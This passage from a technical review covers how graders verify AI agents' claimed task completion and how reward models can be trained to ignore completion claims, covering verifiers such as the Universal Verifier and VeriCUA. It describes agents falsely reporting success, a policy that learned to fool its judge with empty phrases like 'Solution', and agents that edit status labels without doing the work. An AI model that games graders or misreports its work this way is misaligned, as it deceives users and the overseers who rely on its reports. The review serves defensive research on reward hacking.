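Microsoft's Universal Verifier, which Rosset and colleagues built for web tasks, reads the agent's final answer but treats it as a claim to check. One of their example tasks is to find the best men's face wash according to *GQ* or *Men's Health* and then buy it on Amazon.

The verifier first writes a list of criteria from the instruction alone. For the face wash, the agent must identify the recommended product, find it on Amazon, and take the purchase as far as it may without further permission. An early version wrote and scored the criteria in one call, and it tended to write criteria that the agent had already met. Andrade and colleagues found the same problem with a single call.

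Badly written criteria can also make a grader too strict. In one task, the user asked for a live music event on Eventbrite and songs by its performers on Spotify. An earlier list of criteria also required ticket information and links, which the user had not requested, so a good attempt scored 5 out of 9 and failed. Without these requirements, it scored 5 out of 6 and passed. Rosset and colleagues attribute about half of their total improvement to better criteria.

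The criteria must also be independent, so that each mistake is penalized only once. Some criteria are conditional. For example, if a user asks for the price of a window seat on a direct flight, the criterion about the price applies only if such a flight exists.

Next, the verifier rates how relevant each screenshot is to each criterion and keeps the few most relevant to each. In the face wash example, the early screenshots mostly concern the recommendation and the last ones the purchase. This selection makes the grader less likely to overlook a decisive screenshot among dozens of others, or never see it because it came early in the attempt. The verifier then notes what each selected screenshot shows about its criterion and uses these notes to decide which conditional criteria apply.

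It scores the criteria twice, first using only the text of the agent's actions and then adding the screenshots. Rosset and colleagues introduced the first pass because a model that can see the screenshots may use them to support claims the agent had no basis for making. A difference between the two passes flags a claim for closer inspection.

When a claim conflicts with a screenshot, the grader relies on the screenshot. One agent reported that an image-captioning model had improved a standard score by 6.2 percent, but the abstract the agent had opened gave 2.8 percent, so the attempt failed. The grader also penalizes claims that have no evidence, but not the omission of a fact that the screenshots confirm.

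A separate pass checks for side effects that no criterion covers. In one case, the user asked only to compare shipping options for a car part, but the agent put the part in a shopping cart.

#### Separate scores for process and outcome

The verifier returns two scores. The process score measures how well the agent carried out the steps, using the set $\mathcal{A}$ of criteria that apply:

$$r_{\text{proc}} = \frac{\sum_{i \in \mathcal{A}} \text{points earned}_i}{\sum_{i \in \mathcal{A}} \text{points available}_i}$$

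The outcome score is 1 if a reasonable user would consider the task done, and 0 otherwise. Suppose an agent finds the right product but reaches a login page it has no password for, and reports this clearly. It can receive full marks for process, but its outcome score is 0.

Keeping the process score separate from the outcome score prevents sensible-looking steps from making up for a missing result. It also avoids blaming the agent for a website's failure. But a developer who trains on the process score alone rewards steps that usually accompany success, so that score is also an indicator of success.

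### How much of the improvement comes from the model

Rosset and colleagues compared their verifier with two earlier graders. WebVoyager's grader receives the screenshots and the agent's final answer, but not the list of actions. WebJudge receives the actions and the most relevant screenshots. Its designers left out the final answer because they knew it could be false. The two graders also differ in ways other than whether they see the agent's answer.

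The comparison uses Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement with human labels beyond what chance would produce. If $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ is the rate expected by chance, then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

so a kappa of 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. These are the results for outcome labels on 140 attempts that Microsoft's own experts had labelled:

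| Grader | Underlying model | False-positive rate | Recall | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | GPT-4o | 45% | 76% | 0.31 |
| WebVoyager | GPT-5.2 | 10% | 56% | 0.43 |
| WebJudge | o4-mini | 22% | 67% | 0.44 |
| WebJudge | GPT-5.2 | 7% | 43% | 0.33 |
| Universal Verifier | GPT-4o | 36% | 88% | 0.53 |
| Universal Verifier | o4-mini | 15% | 75% | 0.59 |
| Universal Verifier | GPT-5.2 | 1% | 68% | 0.64 |

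Running the older graders on GPT-5.2 greatly reduced their false positives, but they also missed many more successes, and WebJudge's kappa fell. Rosset and colleagues conclude that their verifier's advantage comes from its design, not from the newer model.

That is only partly right, because with GPT-4o the Universal Verifier still passed 36 percent of failures, not far below WebVoyager's 45 percent with the same model. The near-zero rate also required the newer model. The design's clearest contribution was to combine fewer false positives with higher recall on this set, whichever model was used. It also requires many model calls, with 65 for a typical attempt containing 47 screenshots.

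The 1 percent figure is probably optimistic, because Rosset and colleagues repeatedly tested the verifier on these 140 attempts while developing it. A second set of 106 attempts, labelled by outside annotators, is a better test. The false-positive rates there were 60 percent for WebVoyager, 40 percent for WebJudge and 8 percent for the Universal Verifier. The two older graders each recognised 88 percent of successes, while the Universal Verifier recognised 69 percent. With GPT-5.2, WebVoyager had a false-positive rate of 28 percent and WebJudge 26 percent.

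The two sets form a benchmark called CUAVerifierBench. Annotators labelled the second set both before and after seeing the verifier's verdict and reasoning. Measured against the earlier labels, the verifier's kappa was only 0.39, and it recognised 38 percent of successes. Against the later labels, its kappa was 0.58, about the same as the agreement between two annotators (0.53 to 0.57). Rosset and colleagues rely on this second result when they say that the verifier agrees with people as often as they agree with each other.

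After seeing the verifier's reasoning, the annotators changed 34 outcome labels, 31 of them from success to failure in agreement with the verifier. Some of these changes corrected real mistakes. For example, one annotator had passed an agent that was looking for the cheapest Porsche 911 meeting several conditions, then noticed a cheaper listing in the same results. Still, labels that people revise after reading a grader's argument are not independent evidence of the grader's accuracy. The evidence for the verifier's low false-positive rate is stronger, because the rate was 5 percent with the earlier labels and 4 percent with the revised ones.

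### Inspecting the resulting state

A screenshot may not show whether a task succeeded. If the user asks an agent to export a presentation as an image, the presentation window can look the same whether or not the file exists. *Interactive Reward Agent* (Shi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) therefore gives a grader access to the computer after the attempt. The grader writes a list of conditions, then checks each one by reading files and settings, opening documents or using the screen.

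GPT-5.5 correctly judged 78.5 percent of 321 desktop attempts from the first and last screenshots, and 86.9 percent with these tools. The improvement came mainly from recognising more successes. The best of four earlier screenshot graders wrongly passed 9 of 150 failed attempts and recognised 65.5 percent of successes, while the grader with tools wrongly passed 8 of 169 and recognised 77.6 percent. In one case, an agent had correctly changed a spreadsheet from the command line, but the open window still showed the old values. The screenshot grader marked the attempt as a failure, while the grader with tools read the file and marked the attempt as a success.

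The grader also worked as a training reward. An agent trained on its verdicts succeeded on 34.0 percent of the OSWorld desktop benchmark, compared with 34.9 percent for one trained on the benchmark's own programmed checks. But the grader could pass incomplete attempts at longer tasks. Its reward is the fraction of conditions met, and any score above 0.8 counts as success, so an attempt that misses one of six conditions would pass.

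A grader can also change what it inspects. It may alter a setting while clicking through menus, so Shi and colleagues reran the benchmark's check after each inspection to get the correct label.

#### VeriCUA and the option to abstain

*VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) sets stricter rules for what counts as proof. Its grader first explores the application to find where it stores its data, then writes the requirements. The grader can read files, databases and settings through a fixed set of read-only commands, and must link every finding to a command it ran.

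The grader classifies each finding as either "asserted" or "attested". The agent's completion message is asserted evidence, so the grader can use it to decide where to look but never to establish that a requirement is met. A database query or a screenshot from after the action is attested. The grader also distinguishes stored data from what the screen displays, because edited text can appear on a screen without being saved.

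In a live application, the grader needs one attested finding from stored data to confirm a requirement, and two separate checks that both count against the requirement to reject it. Otherwise the requirement remains unknown. The grader passes the attempt if every mandatory requirement is confirmed, fails it if any is rejected, and otherwise abstains.

Sun and colleagues compared VeriCUA with a model that saw only the instruction and the final screenshot, and with a program that a model had written to check the application. All three used Gemini 3 Flash. Each cell gives the false-positive rate followed by recall:

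| Benchmark | Final screenshot | Generated program | VeriCUA | Attempts VeriCUA decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld (phone) | 15.4% / 69.7% | 16.9% / 84.8% | 7.7% / 87.9% | 82% |
| OSWorld (desktop) | 27.9% / 75.0% | 25.9% / 78.1% | 13.9% / 71.3% | 78% |
| ScienceBoard (scientific software) | 24.8% / 60.0% | 21.7% / 72.5% | 5.4% / 60.0% | 70% |

Abstentions count as rejections in these rates, which lowers recall but can't add false positives. On the attempts it decided, VeriCUA was right 95.1, 88.7 and 91.6 percent of the time. It probably abstained on the harder attempts, so these accuracies are not directly comparable with those of graders that had to judge every attempt.

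The AndroidWorld result rests on small numbers. VeriCUA passed 3 of 41 failed attempts, and the screenshot grader passed about 6, as inferred from its precision and recall. The OSWorld result is more substantial, and it may understate VeriCUA's performance. Sun and colleagues report that about 18 of VeriCUA's 28 false positives on OSWorld were attempts that the benchmark's check had wrongly marked as failures.

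A grader needs more than access to the application. The generated programs could read the same stored data as VeriCUA, but had almost as many false positives as the screenshot grader, or slightly more. A program written without first exploring the application can check the wrong data.

Reading stored data did not itself lower VeriCUA's false positives on AndroidWorld either. It passed 3 of 41 failures both with stored data and with only the screen to inspect. Stored data did raise the share of attempts it decided from 45 to 82 percent, and the share of successes it recognised from 57.6 to 87.9 percent. The strict rules probably limited false positives in both versions, and the extra evidence let VeriCUA recognise more successes.

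VeriCUA rejected about 80 percent of the false completion reports in the three benchmarks. In one case, a user asked for one video and the agent recorded three. Both other graders passed the attempt, but VeriCUA rejected it after reading the phone's media store.

The advantage is less consistent when a grader has only a recording. On 1,019 recorded attempts with human labels, VeriCUA was right 87.2 percent of the time and a single call to the same model was right 87.0 percent of the time. On the 284 hardest, VeriCUA was right 70.4 percent of the time and the single call 57.0 percent.

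#### Graders that find the evidence but misjudge it

*AJ-Bench* tested graders on 516 attempts at search, file, database and office tasks. It restored the final state of each environment and let graders investigate it with tools. The tools raised graders' average F1 but did not always reduce false positives.

With tools, DeepSeek-V3.2's recall on the file tasks rose from 69.5 to 91.4 percent, but it still passed about half of the failures. On tasks that required a deep web search, its false-positive rate rose from 20.6 to 36.1 percent. Other results were better, such as GPT-5-mini's false-positive rate on spreadsheet tasks, which fell from 36.8 to 8.8 percent.

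Most of the remaining errors came from misinterpreting evidence rather than failing to gather it. On the file tasks, Shi and colleagues attribute about 56 percent of DeepSeek's errors to misreading what a tool returned, and 37 percent to faulty reasoning from correct evidence. In one case, an agent had to move every file with duplicate content into a separate folder. The grader found seven pairs of duplicates, with one file from each pair still in its original place. It also identified the correct reading of the instruction, but called the agent's reading "defensible" and passed the attempt. This looks much like agreement bias, and better evidence did not prevent it.

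### How strict the grader should be

The effect of a grader's strictness depends on how often the agent succeeds. Suppose an agent succeeds in 20 of 100 attempts, and the graders have the error rates that Rosset and colleagues measured on their 140 attempts. WebVoyager with GPT-4o would pass about 15 successes and 36 failures, so only about 30 percent of the attempts it rewards would be successes. The Universal Verifier with GPT-5.2 would pass about 14 successes and 1 failure.

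WebJudge with GPT-5.2 would pass about 9 successes and 6 failures. It and the Universal Verifier are both strict and would report almost the same success rate, around 14 percent, but 39 percent of the attempts WebJudge rewards would be failures, compared with 6 percent for the Universal Verifier.

The same error rates determine how well a grader can measure progress. If $s$ is the agent's true success rate, the grader reports

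$$\text{measured rate} = \text{FPR} + (\text{recall} - \text{FPR}) \times s$$

where FPR is the false-positive rate. If the agent improves from 20 to 60 percent, the measured rate rises by 27 points with the Universal Verifier and by only 12 with WebVoyager. A developer who knows both error rates can solve the equation for $s$, but only while those rates stay the same, which they may not do once a policy trains against the grader.

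For training, a strict grader that rejects some successes in order to reward fewer failures is a reasonable default if the successes it rejects are a random selection. If it always rejects one valid way of doing a task, the policy will learn to avoid that way. A grader that passes very few attempts can also leave the policy with almost nothing to learn from, especially on hard tasks where successes are already rare. If the grader can abstain, a person can review the undecided attempts, or the developer can leave them out of training instead of scoring them as failures.

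### Confirmation pages and status fields

Even a grader that ignores the agent's claims can mistake another indicator for the outcome. A page showing "your refund is complete" is better evidence than the agent's message, because the agent normally has to submit a form to reach it. But the page can appear even if the payment company later rejects the refund. A "refunded" label in the shop's database can be wrong for the same reason, and some agents can write to that database directly.

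Rosset and colleagues describe a human annotator who made this mistake. A user wanted a weekly house cleaner, and the agent selected "weekly" in a website's search filter. The annotator took this as proof that the agent had met the requirement. But the agent had found its recommended cleaner elsewhere, and nothing in the record showed that this cleaner offered a weekly service.

VeriCUA's distinction between asserted and attested evidence reduces the problem but does not remove it. Reading a file counts as attested evidence, even though the agent may have written the file. If the user asked for a note with certain text, the file is the outcome, so reading it shows whether the agent succeeded. If the file is a log with the line "backup complete", that line may only be the agent's own claim of completion, written to a file.

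For each check, the developer can ask what could produce the evidence if the task had failed. In the case of a refund, the answers might be:

| Evidence | What could produce it without a refund |
|---|---|
| The agent's message | The agent writes a sentence |
| A confirmation page | The website accepts the form, but the payment fails |
| A "refunded" label in the shop's database | The agent or another program changes the label |
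| The payment company's record of the transfer | An error or intrusion at the payment company |

The criterion should name the outcome, such as "the customer received $686", rather than the evidence, such as "the order has the label 'refunded'". The grader should use the record that is hardest for the agent to change. It also needs the records from before the attempt, since an earlier refund for the same order could have left a genuine record at the payment company. For this reason, VeriCUA's software saves a copy of the application's data before an AndroidWorld attempt. If the grader can read only the shop's label, it can establish that the order was marked as refunded, but it should abstain on whether the customer received the money.

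## Training the reward model to ignore the indicator

A developer who can train the reward model can also change what it learns from its input, and most methods do this by changing the training data. Ordinary data contains few failures that carry the indicator and few successes without it.

### Making the missing cases

Agents produce some of these cases naturally, and a developer can make more by editing one element of a record. For example, removing a refund call but keeping the agent's claim of success makes the claim false. If the developer instead keeps the call and replaces the claim with "is there anything else I can help with?", the record shows a success that the agent never claims. For robots, rewinding video similarly breaks the link between progress and elapsed time.

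Researchers already make such edits to test graders. *ARE* (2025) describes editing a correct sequence of actions in ways known either to keep it valid or to break it. *AgentSynth* (2025) starts from successes that people have confirmed and creates harmless variations and near misses, such as a file saved under an almost correct name. Its grader passed 12 percent of the near misses and 94 percent of the harmless variations.

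The same edits could supply training data, but they must include harmless ones. If a developer edits records only to create failures, the model can learn to recognise signs of editing, such as a reply that refers to a missing step. *ARE* also warns that edited records may not resemble what real agents produce, so natural false successes are worth including too.

The outcome labels also have to be right. *SeekJudge* (2026) compares programmed checks with a model-based judge on about 1,000 computer-use attempts. People reviewed every disagreement without knowing which method had produced which verdict, and they agreed with the judge more often than with the checks. Training on labels from a check that rejects valid work would teach the reward model to give accurate reports low scores.

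### A two-feature example

A small Bradley-Terry model shows what each kind of pair contributes. Let $o$ be 1 if the attempt succeeded and 0 if it failed, and let $c$ be 1 if the agent claimed success and 0 if it did not. The reward is

$$\hat r = w_o\, o + w_c\, c$$

where training chooses the two weights. Three kinds of pair compare a success with a failure:

| Pair | Success | Failure | Difference in reward |
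|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | With claim | Without claim | $w_o + w_c$ |
| Matched | With claim | With claim | $w_o$ |
| Reversed | Without claim | With claim | $w_o - w_c$ |

Suppose people choose the success in 95 percent of pairs, which corresponds to a reward difference of 2.94. If all the pairs are ordinary, any two weights that add up to 2.94 fit the data equally well. *RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point about perfectly correlated features in general.

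The training procedure then determines the weights. If gradient descent starts from zero and both inputs are equally strong, each gets half of the 2.94. If the claim's signal is three times as strong, the claim gets nine tenths, so $w_c$ is 2.65 and $w_o$ is 0.29. With these weights, the model predicts that people will choose a falsely claimed success over a real but unclaimed one 91 percent of the time.

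When matched pairs are added, the claim cancels out of them, so the reward model can fit them only by setting $w_o$ to 2.94. That value also fits the ordinary pairs without any contribution from the claim, so the claim's weight falls to zero.

This works fully only if the model always reads the outcome correctly. Suppose it does so 90 percent of the time. With equal numbers of ordinary and matched pairs, the best-fitting weights are about 2.2 for the outcome and 1.7 for the claim. The claim still helps predict the ordinary pairs whose outcomes the model misreads, and the matched pairs can't lower its weight because the claim cancels out of them.

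Reversed pairs, in which only the worse attempt claims success, can train the reward model to ignore the claim. If they are as common as pairs in which only the better attempt claims success, the claim doesn't help predict which attempt is better, so its best weight is zero. This holds however badly the model judges outcomes, provided its errors don't depend on the claim. The training set therefore needs successes without the claim as well as failures with it. Too many reversed pairs would give the claim a negative weight, and the reward model would penalise agents for truthfully reporting success.

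When both responses in a pair fail but only one claims success, the developer must choose how to label them. Labelling them as a tie pushes $w_c$ directly towards zero. A developer might instead label the honest failure as better, because a false report does additional harm. In this simple formula, that preference would also lower the reward for true claims. A neural network can learn to penalise only false claims, but it needs plenty of true ones in the data.

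### Choosing which attempts to compare

Sometimes a developer has a fixed collection of recordings and can choose only which ones people compare. Tien and colleagues suggested that this choice could help separate causes from correlates. Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) tested the idea in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, using Confusing Minigrid, a benchmark they built.

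The benchmark has six tasks in small grid worlds. In three of them, the agent walks to a goal while holding a glass of water, which ripples when the agent moves and settles when it stops. An agent that goes straight to the goal and stops there ends with calm water, so calm water predicts success. But the agent could calm the water by stopping anywhere. In the other three tasks, the goal has a usual position or colour in 90 percent of the training environments, but not in the test environments.

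Chen and colleagues' method, IMPEC, builds a ranked list of attempts. Its reward model is a Bayesian neural network, which keeps a range of plausible values for each weight. If $\theta$ stands for the weights, $T$ for the current list and $\psi_\xi$ for the position of a new attempt $\xi$ in that list, the method selects the attempt with the largest information gain:

$$I = H(\theta \mid T, \xi) - H(\theta \mid \psi_\xi, T, \xi)$$

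Here $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, so $I$ is how much we expect learning the attempt's place on the list to reduce uncertainty about the weights. The method then finds that place by comparing the attempt with a few already on the list. Its position implies how it compares with all the others, so a few comparisons can produce many training pairs.

The standard method and IMPEC were each allowed 300 answers on four tasks and 600 on the other two. The table gives the average true return of the trained policies over five runs, with the standard deviation. The last column is the p-value for IMPEC being better.

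| Task | Standard training | IMPEC | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty grid (water) | 12.9 ± 8.2 | 18.1 ± 2.2 | 0.10 |
| Moving obstacles (water) | 7.2 ± 6.6 | 11.8 ± 2.8 | 0.09 |
| Lava (water) | 8.7 ± 12.8 | 17.7 ± 2.0 | 0.08 |
| Lava (usual position) | 3.5 ± 1.3 | 7.2 ± 2.2 | 0.01 |
| Fetch a key (usual colour) | 10.6 ± 2.9 | 11.5 ± 1.2 | 0.26 |
| Go to a door (usual position) | 1.6 ± 0.3 | 1.7 ± 0.5 | 0.37 |

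The averages differ mainly because some standard runs learned to reward the wrong feature and failed badly. In a separate test with 25 runs of each method, 2 runs failed with IMPEC and 6 with standard training (p = 0.08). Selecting comparisons by uncertainty without building a ranked list also led to 6 failures, so it was not enough on its own. The results are promising but statistically weak. The labels also contained little noise, and a wrong label could do more damage in IMPEC because the method derives other comparisons from it.

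More data also helped the standard method, but some runs still failed with 900 comparisons, and the variation between runs fell to IMPEC's level only with 1,500. Chen and colleagues describe this as ten times IMPEC's data, counting only the 150 pairs IMPEC started with. IMPEC also used 150 answers for ranking, so the standard method took closer to five times the human effort.

However the comparisons are chosen, they can only include attempts in the collection. For example, if no recording shows the agent standing still away from the goal, nobody can compare such an attempt with a success.

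### Mismatched answers

For language models, Liu and colleagues created new comparisons by borrowing answers from other prompts. They started with 700,000 pairs of answers, in which the preferred answer was longer about 60 percent of the time. For each prompt, they added answers from two randomly chosen examples. They labeled an answer written for the prompt as better than a borrowed one, even if the borrowed one had won its original comparison, and they labeled two borrowed answers as tied.

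A long, well-formatted answer that won in its own context therefore loses or ties in the new ones. Long, well-formatted answers become about equally common among winners and losers, without anyone having to list length and formatting as indicators.

Most of the new comparisons are too easy to be useful, so Liu and colleagues scored a random half of them with an ordinary reward model and kept those where its predicted probability was wrong by at least 0.2. They then trained a new model on the original data and the comparisons they kept, 2.4 million examples in all.

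On RewardBench, a standard test of whether reward models rank better answers higher, average accuracy rose from 80.6 to 84.2 percent. Accuracy rose from 51.5 to 65.6 percent on difficult chat questions but fell from 94.6 to 90.6 percent on reasoning. A language model trained on the new rewards wrote answers averaging 1,723 characters, compared with 2,416 under the ordinary reward model. Its length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 rose from 33.5 to 52.5 percent. Leaving out the ties made little difference.

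Liu and colleagues also planted an indicator. They added "Sure, here is the response:" to 10 percent of the preferred answers in the training data, trained both kinds of reward model, and had each choose the best of 8 or 64 answers. The ordinary model favoured answers with the phrase, and the model trained on mismatched answers favoured them less.

For completion claims, this method would leave out the most important comparison, which is between real and false success. A borrowed record that says "your refund has been processed" would lose to one about the right customer, which would reduce the reward for that sentence. But the method compares relevant records with irrelevant ones, and a false claim of success on the right task counts as relevant. Under the same rules, a failed attempt at the right task would even beat a successful attempt at another task.

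### Rewriting what matters

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh et al., 2025) comes closer to the matched pairs of the two-feature example. Its method, Crome, uses a language model to list the attributes that make an answer to a given question good, such as factual accuracy. The language model then rewrites an answer to make one of these attributes better or worse while changing as little else as possible. The reward model is trained to score the improved version above the original, and the original above the degraded version.

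Rewriting can change other features too. For example, making an answer clearer may also make it longer. Crome therefore attaches pairs of answers, both original and rewritten, to an unrelated question. Neither answer is relevant to that question, so the pair counts as a tie. As in Liu and colleagues' method, Crome keeps for training only the new pairs that an ordinary reward model gets wrong or predicts with low confidence.

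If $\Delta$ is the difference between the rewards of two answers, training minimises

$$-\sum_{\text{preferences}} \log \sigma(\Delta) \;-\; \frac{\lambda}{2} \sum_{\text{ties}} \big[\log \sigma(\Delta) + \log \sigma(-\Delta)\big]$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\lambda$, set to 1, is the weight given to ties. The first sum is the usual Bradley-Terry loss. The second is smallest when the two rewards are equal. A tied pair costs 0.69 if the rewards are equal and 1.55 if they differ by 3.

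Srivastava and colleagues compared Crome with ordinary training and with Liu and colleagues' mismatched-answer method. With Gemma-2-9B as the base model and a grader that compares two answers directly, RewardBench accuracy was 81.2 percent for ordinary training, 82.5 percent for the mismatched-answer method and 87.8 percent for Crome. With Qwen2.5-7B, the gains were smaller, and Crome scored below the mismatched-answer method on RewardBench's difficult chat questions (61.7 against 64.8 percent).

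They also used reWordBench, which changes test answers in ways that should not affect the ranking, such as paraphrasing them or adding irrelevant text. Crome did better on 21 of the 23 kinds of change. But the changes reduced accuracy by similar proportions for both methods, 19.8 percent for Crome and 21.5 percent for mismatched answers, so much of Crome's advantage on the altered answers comes from being more accurate on the original ones. Training on the rewritten answers without ties was less robust than every version that included ties.

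Liu and colleagues tested length and a planted phrase, while Srivastava and colleagues tested wording, punctuation and irrelevant text. Neither study tested completion claims or agent trajectories. Crome would be easier to adapt to agents, because its rewrites could remove an attribute such as "the agent issued the refund". But the rewriting model would have to change the tool calls and their results consistently, which is harder than degrading a written answer.

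### Adding failures that carry the cue

Direct evidence that training on such failures helps comes from graders of reasoning problems. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found the problem when a training run collapsed. The policy had begun to answer with only phrases like "Solution" or "Thought process:". Its grader, Qwen2.5-72B, accepted these as correct even though it had a reference answer.

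Zhao and colleagues started with an existing dataset of 160,000 graded answers. They sampled 20,000 of its questions, had GPT-4o mini write solutions, and kept only the first sentence of each solution, such as "To solve the problem, we need to find the mode, median, and average". They labelled all of these sentences as failures and added them to the original dataset, where they made up one in nine of the examples used to train a 7-billion-parameter grader.

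The table gives false-positive rates for ten empty answers on five benchmarks, and agreement (Cohen's kappa) with human verdicts on 500 ordinary answers. The "worst" column gives the highest false-positive rate for any one empty answer on any benchmark.

| Grader | False positives, average | False positives, worst | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% | 0.88 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% | 0.80 |
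| Qwen2.5-7B trained on 160,000 answers | 1.1% | 11.5% | 0.91 |
| The same with 20,000 added failures | 0.1% | 2.9% | 0.90 |

Ordinary training on graded answers accounts for most of the fall in the average rate. Training on the added failures removed most of the remaining rate, with almost no loss of agreement on ordinary answers. The improvement extended to single punctuation marks and to the word for "solution" in other languages, even though none of the ten tested phrases appeared among the added failures.

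The study does not show how few additions would have been enough. An opening phrase is also an easier case than a completion claim, because an answer that contains only the phrase is obviously empty, while an answer that falsely claims success can contain many plausible steps.

### Graders fine-tuned on agent trajectories

Several groups have fine-tuned graders on agent trajectories. *SEAgent* (2025) describes a 7-billion-parameter grader for desktop software, trained on 860 verdicts by GPT-4o rather than on verified outcomes. Given every screenshot, it reached 71.6 percent precision on AgentRewardBench, compared with 25.4 percent for the untrained model. This comparison exaggerates the benefit of training, since the untrained model reached 64.1 percent when given only the last screenshot.

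*SEAgent* reports precision and negative predictive value (the share of rejected attempts that really failed), and we can work out the other rates from these. The overall success rate in a test set must lie between the success rate among attempts a grader passes and the success rate among those it rejects. On professional and office software, these two rates were 23.5 and 24.0 percent for the untrained model with all screenshots, so about 24 percent of all attempts succeeded. The last two columns follow from that figure.

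| Grader | Precision | False-positive rate | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, last screenshot | 31.8% | 21–25% | 31–37% |
| Fine-tuned, all screenshots | 69.3% | 4–5% | 32–34% |
| GPT-4o, all screenshots | 70.4% | 6% | 47–49% |

The fine-tuned grader passed far fewer failures and recognised about as many successes as before. This improvement carried over to software other than the Chrome browser, the only source of its training data. But the results don't show whether the grader relied less on the agent's claims, because its input changed along with the training and the results don't separate failures the agent reported as successes from failures it admitted.

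*CODA* (2025) describes a larger grader, with 72 billion parameters, trained on 4,700 verdicts by GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its developers kept only verdicts that matched verified results, and precision improved on two benchmarks outside the training data. This filter keeps wrong labels out of the training set, but it also removes any false success that fooled the model judging it, and those are the most useful examples for training a grader. Relabelling them as failures would keep them in the data.

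Training a grader on verified outcomes alone doesn't stop it from relying on the agent's account. *R2E-Gym* (2025) describes a 14-billion-parameter grader trained on correct and incorrect attempts to fix software bugs. It reads the agent's thoughts, actions and final code change. Its accuracy was 71.8 percent with all of this, 68.8 percent without the thoughts, and 68.0 percent with the code change alone, so the thoughts helped on average. But in one failed attempt that the grader passed, the text with the highest attention weights included "The fix works". This is a single case, and attention weights are weak evidence that the phrase caused the grader to pass the attempt.

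The grader picked a correct fix from 26 candidates for 42.8 percent of problems. Combining its score with the results of tests run on the code raised that share to 51.0 percent. The tests gave evidence of whether a fix worked, which was missing from the written record.

Advani's text classifiers were also trained with verified outcomes as labels. But when GPT-4o rewrote honest failures to sound successful, the classifiers' verdicts changed about as often as the prompted graders' did. None of these studies trained a grader on pairs that differed only in a completion claim and then measured its false-positive rate on false successes, so the benefit of such training for agents is still inferred from simpler settings.

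### Ensembles and penalties for disagreement

Another approach trains several reward models and treats their disagreement as a sign of error. If $\mu$ is the average of their scores and $s$ is the standard deviation, the policy receives

$$\hat r_{\text{penalised}} = \mu - k s$$

where $k$ sets the strength of the penalty. This reduces the reward for behaviour that only some members overrate. Summarising earlier research, Liu and colleagues write that ensembles mitigate reward hacking but do not eliminate it.

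A shared indicator defeats the penalty. Suppose five models score how much better a false success is than an honest failure, which should be zero if only the outcome counts:

| | Five scores | Average | Standard deviation | Penalised score ($k = 1$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All learned the claim | 2.5, 2.6, 2.7, 2.7, 2.8 | 2.66 | 0.10 | 2.56 |
| Two learned the claim | 2.6, 2.7, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 | 1.24 | 1.15 | 0.09 |

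The penalty nearly removes the error in the second case but hardly affects it in the first. The first case is likely when all members train on the same data. In the two-feature example, ordinary pairs allow any weights that add up to 2.94, so an ensemble spread across that whole range would disagree strongly about false successes. But networks with similar designs and starting points tend to give most of the weight to whichever feature is easier to extract. Their agreement then results from their shared training procedure and is little evidence of whether the claim matters.

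Asking one grader several times has the same weakness. Zhao and colleagues let Qwen2.5-7B reason step by step and took a majority vote over five verdicts. Its average false-positive rate on empty answers rose from 12.6 to 40.4 percent, while the 72-billion-parameter model's rate fell from 66.8 to 50.9 percent. For the invented claims in the simulated support desk, Mohammadi tried a stricter rule that flagged a run if any of several verdicts flagged it. This caught 36 percent of the claims.

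Requiring unanimous approval helps to the extent that the graders make different mistakes. If three graders each pass 20 percent of false successes, only 0.8 percent get past all three when their errors are independent, but 20 percent do when they all pass the same ones. Unanimity also lowers recall, since three independent graders that each pass 90 percent of real successes will all pass only 73 percent of them.

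Some recent systems give each grader a different job. *Fara-7B* (2025) combines three graders with different prompts, but the combination still has a false-positive rate of 16.7 percent, with a recall of 81.6 percent. *Fara-1.5* (2026) requires approval from three graders, which check whether the task was done correctly, whether the agent worked efficiently, and whether it consulted the user when it should have. Only the first directly judges the outcome, so the other two offer limited protection against a false success. *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report* (2026) describes several fine-tuned graders that apply different rules and must all agree that a phone agent reached its goal. Graders with different rules may still all be wrong if they read the same misleading screen.

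Ensemble members that use different evidence are a better choice. One could read the agent's messages, another only the tool calls, and a third the final database. They would then disagree when the agent falsely claimed to have issued a refund. Advani's classifier and best grader worked quite differently, and their scores had a correlation of only 0.41. Combining them raised AUROC modestly, from 0.834 to 0.855, but both still relied on the written record.

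### Indicators nobody varied and evidence nobody supplied

Balancing one indicator doesn't stop the grader from relying on another that still predicts the labels. If every success in the training set ends with a confirmation page, a grader trained to ignore the agent's claims can rely on the page instead. The mismatched-answer method covers unlisted features of style only because borrowing whole answers happens to vary them. A policy may also find an indicator that never appeared in the grader's training data, which is one reason to keep labelling new attempts while the policy trains.

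Training also can't supply evidence that the input lacks, such as the stored data that Sun and colleagues let their grader read to check whether an edit was saved. Suppose a developer trains a grader on final screenshots and agents' messages, and agents claim to have saved the document equally often whether or not they did. Neither the claim nor the screenshot then predicts the label, so if half the documents were saved, the grader can do no better than score every attempt 0.5. A grader whose accuracy falls to chance once the indicator is balanced probably had no other usable evidence, and it needs access to the file more than further training examples.

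## Checking the reward while a policy trains against it

A reward model can pass its tests and then fail during training without changing. Its false-positive rate is an average over the kinds of failed attempt in the test set, and training changes how common each kind is. Suppose 98 percent of an agent's failed refunds are plain failures, and the grader passes 2 percent of them. In the other 2 percent, the agent changes the order's label to "refunded" without sending any money, and the grader passes 90 percent of those. The overall false-positive rate is 3.8 percent, which looks excellent. But training makes the label change more common because it is rewarded far more often than plain failure. Once it accounts for 80 percent of failures, the same grader passes 72 percent of all failures.

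A crossed test can miss behaviour like this, so the developer has to keep measuring real outcomes while the policy trains.

### What policies have learned from flawed rewards

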